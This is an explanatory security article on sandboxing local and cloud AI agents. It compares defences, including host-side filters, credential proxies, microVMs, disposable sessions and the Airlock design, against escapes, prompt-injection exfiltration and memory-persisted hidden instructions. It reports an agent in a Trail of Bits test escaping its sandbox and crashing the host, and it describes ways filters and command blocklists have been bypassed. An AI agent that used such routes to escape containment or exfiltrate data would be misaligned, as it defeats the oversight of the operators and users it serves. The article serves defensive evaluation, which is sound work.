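| The agent's code exploits the hypervisor on the user's computer | Removed | The code runs on another computer |
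| Malicious software on the user's computer alters the sandbox's system files | Removed | Anthropic builds the sandbox on its own servers |
| Code with root in the sandbox turns off the outbound filter | Reduced | The filter runs outside the sandbox, but it can still have flaws |
| The sandbox lacks a published kernel fix | Reduced | The provider can update its servers without waiting for users, but may still be slow |
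| Code steals keys stored on the user's computer | Reduced | It cannot open them directly, but a connected folder may contain some |
| A prompt injection sends files through an approved address | Unchanged | The agent may still have permission to read the files and contact the address |
| A misled agent misuses the browser, computer use or local tool servers | Unchanged while the desktop application is connected | The agent still has access to them |
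| A program on the user's computer trusts a file that the agent wrote | Unchanged if the agent can write in a connected folder | The program still runs with the user's rights |
| One escape affects other customers | Added | Customers may share a host |
| The vendor processes and stores private files | Added | The agent works on the vendor's servers |
| Hidden instructions persist in Claude's memory | Added | Cloud sessions use memory, while local Cowork sessions do not |
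| EDR software cannot monitor the agent loop | Added | The loop no longer runs on the user's computer |

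## What protects agents that must still run locally?

Some organizations cannot move their agents to the cloud because their contracts forbid sending documents to an outside processor, or because their computers must stay off the internet. Some defences limit what an attacker can reach once hostile code controls the guest or even the host, while others make it harder for the code to gain that control. The table starts with the defences that limit the damage most.

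| Defence | What it blocks or limits | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer without valuable data | Limits the damage from any escape, including one through the hypervisor | User or administrator | Buying a second computer and copying files to and from it |
| Sharing only connected folders, read-only where possible | Keeps guest root away from the user's other files | Vendor; the user chooses the folders | Extra steps when a task needs another folder |
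| Credentials outside the guest | Stops code in the guest from copying keys | Vendor; users can keep key files out of shared folders | The vendor has to support each service |
| Outbound filter on the host | Stops guest root from turning the filter off | Vendor; users or administrators choose destinations | Some downloads fail |
| Disposable VMs and time limits | Removes malicious changes to the guest and cuts short a long attack | Vendor or technical user | Repeated setup and interrupted tasks |
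| MicroVM | Removes flaws in unneeded simulated devices | Vendor or technical user | Fewer features |
| Smaller guest kernel | Removes some ways to become root in the guest | Vendor | Some software stops working |
| Fast updates | Closes published flaws | Vendor for the guest; user or administrator for the host | Restarts and occasional faults |

### A separate computer

If the agent runs on a computer with no private documents, saved passwords or logged-in accounts, an attacker who escapes the sandbox finds little to steal, even if they used a hypervisor flaw that nobody has reported.

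The user has to copy the invoices to the second computer and the finished spreadsheet back. Much of the benefit disappears if they sign in to their usual email on the second computer, or if it can reach the company's file servers. A separate user account on the main computer costs less. It can protect the user's files if an attacker takes over a hypervisor process running under that account, but not if the attacker becomes root on the host.

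Only 2 of the 26 current sandbox users in Prasakis's survey kept a separate machine for AI. The Trail of Bits tester relied on the same principle when he started his agent on the host, since that computer held nothing particularly important.

### Sharing less of the user's disk

If the hypervisor shares only the folders that the user connects, an attacker with root in the guest needs another flaw to open anything else. The vendor has to build the share this way. In SharedRoot, connecting only one small folder did not give the user this protection, because the underlying share covered the whole Mac.

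Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in local microVMs and lets users choose how much of a project to share with them. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, an agent can have no project folder from the host, full access to one, or read-only access to one plus a private copy inside the VM. With the private copy, the agent cannot plant a settings file for the user's code editor to run unless the user brings the agent's changes into the project. But the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any password files.

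When a user shares a folder with a sandbox as read-only, the host has to enforce that setting. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a design mistake in Docker Sandboxes 0.35.0 to 0.38.0, which enforced the setting only inside the guest when a user added a folder to a running sandbox. The agent's code could still change that folder on the host without exploiting a kernel flaw.

Links cause trouble even when the vendor knows about them. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of the product's published flaws, includes one from September 2026 with a severity of 9.4. On a Mac, the host program that provides the shared folder could follow a link out of it, so a hostile guest could read or change other files on the host. This was a hypervisor flaw in the broad sense, because that program imitates a device for the guest. In another flaw, with a severity of 8.7, the host checked a path and then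 looked it up again, and the guest could change where the path led in between. The host therefore has to work out where a link leads before checking the path, and then use the same file or connection that it checked.

Docker acknowledges that hard links, which give the same file a second name, are a gap in its protection. If a file in the shared folder also has a name elsewhere on the disk, the agent can change it in both places, because Docker's rules apply only to the path inside the folder. Users rarely know which of their files have a second name, so sharing a new folder with copies of the files the agent needs is safer than sharing an old project folder.

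### Keeping keys and the network filter outside

A program on the host can add the user's access key to each request after it leaves the guest. Docker Sandboxes does this for AI services, so code in the guest never holds the key, though it can still use the key through the host program during the session. Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent by default. The SSH agent runs on the host and proves the user's identity to other computers without revealing the private keys, but any process in the sandbox can use it to do so. An attacker might therefore log in to the user's servers during the session, so users who don't need SSH agent forwarding should turn it off.

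The program that adds the keys can also have flaws. In October, stack.watch listed a flaw in which Docker's proxy could send the user's key along with one supplied by code in the guest. The request might then go to an attacker's account, as in the Cowork upload flaw that outsiders reported to Anthropic. A proxy can prevent this by removing any login details it did not add.

The outbound filter belongs on the host for a similar reason. According to its documentation, openccvm, a VM sandbox for Claude, runs its filter inside the guest, and the filter "only binds a non-root agent". Turning the filter on therefore also removes the agent's root access. That is a reasonable precaution, but a guest kernel flaw could give the agent root again.

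Docker's filter runs on the host but has still leaked. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the list of approved destinations did not apply to name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into an address, so code could send data out through them. Another flaw from June let a different kind of traffic through after a restart. Both flaws were design mistakes with medium severity scores.

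A filter also protects little if its list allows too many addresses. Docker warns that its default list includes broad entries, such as every address under googleapis.com, and advises users to remove those they don't need. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends blocking by default and widening access deliberately. Such restrictions sometimes make ordinary work fail. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, 8 had trouble getting networking to work.

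Some products instead try to block dangerous commands, which is a much weaker protection. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Researchers could get around 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass.

### Ending the session

Deleting the VM after each task removes any malicious program that an attacker left in the guest, but it does not undo file theft or changes to a shared folder. Docker's VMs keep their contents until the user deletes them, and several sandboxes can share a folder of instructions and scripts for agents. Hostile code in a sandbox that can write to that folder may influence an agent in another sandbox.

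Trail of Bits recommends a fresh environment for each use and a limit on how long an agent can run. In the company's own test, the agent needed about 12 hours for its last escape, so a two-hour limit would probably have stopped that attempt. In an earlier attempt, however, the agent crashed the host after only an hour. An attacker who hides a finished exploit in a library may need much less time.

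### Making an escape harder

A microVM gives hostile code fewer simulated devices to attack, and Firecracker withstood the Trail of Bits test. But a microVM is only one layer of protection. iximiuz Labs, which runs its users' practice environments on Firecracker and another small hypervisor, reports that recent guest-to-host flaws affected both.

The software around a microVM needs as much care as the microVM itself. stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes in 2026 and describes none of them as caused by the guest's kernel. Most involve file sharing, credentials or networking. The count does not show that Docker's product is worse than others, since some vendors fix such flaws without publishing them. Buyers also lack a good comparison. In a review of 39 papers, Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on the same benchmark.

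A smaller guest kernel leaves out features that the agent does not need. Cowork's guest used a general-purpose Ubuntu kernel in January, according to simonw's *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026), which describes the VM from inside a session. Unprivileged user namespaces, which SharedRoot needed, are one candidate for removal. iximiuz Labs cites an estimate by the security company Edera that they increase the part of the kernel exposed to a container by more than 200%. Removing such features helps most in products where the agent runs as an ordinary user. Docker lets the agent act as root in the guest, so an attacker there does not need a guest kernel flaw to gain root.

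The host can drop features too, such as nested virtualization, which Cozystack told its users to turn off because of Januscape.

Updates remain necessary because the other defences leave some faulty code in place. Trail of Bits now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because fixes can take a long time to reach older distributions. For Cowork, SOCRadar advises checking which kernel the guest is running, since this cannot be determined from the desktop application's version. A user can ask the agent for the kernel version, but the answer may be hard to interpret because distributions add fixes to old versions. The answer also cannot be trusted if hostile code already controls the guest.

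### What could Cowork users change after SharedRoot?

TechRadar told users to apply four safeguards that would have stopped SharedRoot, three of which change the guest's settings. Techzine likewise wrote that people who kept running Cowork locally had to take extra security measures. But the researchers, in the passage TechRadar quotes, describe changes to Cowork itself.

Ordinary users have no documented way to make these changes. Anthropic's architecture overview lists two device settings that let administrators turn off local tool servers and desktop extensions, along with separate controls for network access. Administrators can also restrict which folders people connect. None of these settings changes the guest's kernel, its system-call filter or the file share underlying the connected folders.

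An expert might alter the guest's files directly, since some versions of Claude Desktop did not verify them. But the next update could replace the altered guest, and an application that verifies its guest would probably refuse to start a modified one.

SOCRadar advised users to prefer cloud sessions, avoid running Cowork locally on computers with sensitive files or keys, and replace any credentials that a vulnerable session might have exposed.

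### SideKernel and the people who don't use a sandbox

Prasakis built SideKernel because many people run coding agents with no sandbox. Of the 68 agent users in his survey, 35 had never used one. They could choose more than one reason. The most common, chosen by 21, was that they had never considered it. Eleven knew of no good option, 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort, and 7 considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient.

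A third of the 68 respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among agent users in general. Those who had tried a sandbox complained most about networking, having to set everything up again and sharing files, and he designed SideKernel to address these complaints. A sandbox doesn't have to add work overall. Anthropic reports that adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it.

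When a user starts SideKernel in a project folder on a Mac, it uses Apple's virtualization software to create a new microVM with a stripped-down Linux kernel. The microVM has access to the project folder and comes with Claude Code installed. A program on the host adds the user's Claude login to requests, so the login normally stays out of the microVM. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the user has to approve the transfer from outside the sandbox. The microVM disappears when the session ends, but a command run inside it can save installed software and settings for later sessions.

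Some of these conveniences weaken the protection:

- The agent can change or delete anything in the project folder, and the changes reach the Mac immediately.
- SideKernel automatically makes network services in the guest available on the Mac, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful one.
- The user can cut off the internet, but cannot approve individual sites. Anthropic's service stays reachable, and a report to Anthropic showed that files could leave Cowork through that address.
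- The save command runs in the guest. If hostile code can use it, a malicious change could survive into the next session.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products in 23 tests of useful features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests himself. They checked whether a feature existed, not whether it was pleasant to use or could withstand an attack. He did not measure how much SideKernel slows an agent down, and nobody has given it a formal security review. SideKernel also does little for the 21 people who had never thought about a sandbox. A vendor could reach them by turning a sandbox on by default.

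### Airlock and the second virtual machine

Ordinary host-side controls fail if the agent's code takes over the host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) proposes to keep some of them working even then by running the agent in one VM and its controls in another. The processor and its firmware protect both VMs' memory, so even the host's kernel cannot read or change it.

The agent's VM has two connections to the outside, one for files and one for the network, and both lead to the second VM. If the invoice agent tries to download a library, the second VM checks the destination and opens the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the second VM replaces with real ones in requests to approved services. The second VM also checks each file request and does not follow links out of the shared folder. It logs what the agent does and sends the entries to an outside service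 that never deletes or changes them, so an attacker who later takes over the second VM cannot change the earlier entries.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without Airlock, and tested file and network speed separately.

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 91.4 seconds, up from 85.7 (7%) |
| Average time per task with the outside log | 95.0 seconds (11% above the original) |
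| Local processing per task | 20.7 seconds, up from 15.5 (33%) |
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput, with 2.5 times the delay |
| Large transfers between the agent and its controls | 51% to 70% lower throughput |

The tasks slowed down much less than the local processing because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is approximate, since the number of steps varied between runs. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock. Most of the delay from logging comes from secure web connections, each of which waits about a quarter of a second for the outside service to store its record.

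Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor with the Arm security features that Airlock needs, so they imitated those features in software on a development board. Speeds may differ on a processor that has them. Supporting Intel and AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation.

Airlock also leaves documents that the user keeps on the host exposed if the agent's code takes over the host, although the credentials, network rules and earlier log entries in the second VM should remain safe. The design cannot detect whether a permitted request is harmful either, so an agent could still send an invoice to the wrong person through an approved email service.

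### Reviewing a local agent product

Suppose an accounting firm is considering Tallybird, a fictional desktop agent that sorts invoices in a local VM. The firm's contracts rule out cloud processing. The firm asks the vendor six questions.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| If code becomes root in the guest, which host files can it open? | Only the connected folders. The host shares nothing else and enforces read-only access itself. | The agent's account can see only the connected folder. |
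| Which credentials are in the guest? | One token that works only for this session. The host adds other keys to approved requests. | We encrypt all credentials in the guest. |
| Where does the outbound filter run, and what does it check? | On the host. It covers name lookups and rejects keys from other accounts. | The VM has a firewall that allows only trusted sites. |
| What remains after a task? | The files in the connected folders. We delete the VM, and saving anything else needs approval on the host. | The agent keeps its workspace so that staff can carry on where they left off. |
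| How quickly do you replace a faulty guest kernel? | Here are the dates of our last five kernel updates. The application displays the exact package version in use. | The application updates itself automatically. |
| If a known Linux flaw lets the agent reach other files on the host, do you treat that as a flaw in Tallybird? | Yes. We fix our part and tell customers which versions are affected. | Please report Linux flaws to the Linux developers. |

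Several of the bad answers could be true. The first could be true of a product with SharedRoot's weakness, because the agent's account and guest root may have access to different files. Encrypting credentials in the guest also does not help much if the guest has to decrypt them to use them.

If the vendor gives good answers about files, credentials and flaw reports, but bad ones about the filter, leftover data and kernel updates, the firm could still try Tallybird on a spare computer with copies of one month's invoices and no other client files. It could ask the vendor how to reset the VM after each batch, and set its office firewall to let that computer contact only the services the task needs. If the answer about files were also bad, the firm should not install Tallybird on an accountant's everyday laptop, because the firm would have no setting to narrow the file share.
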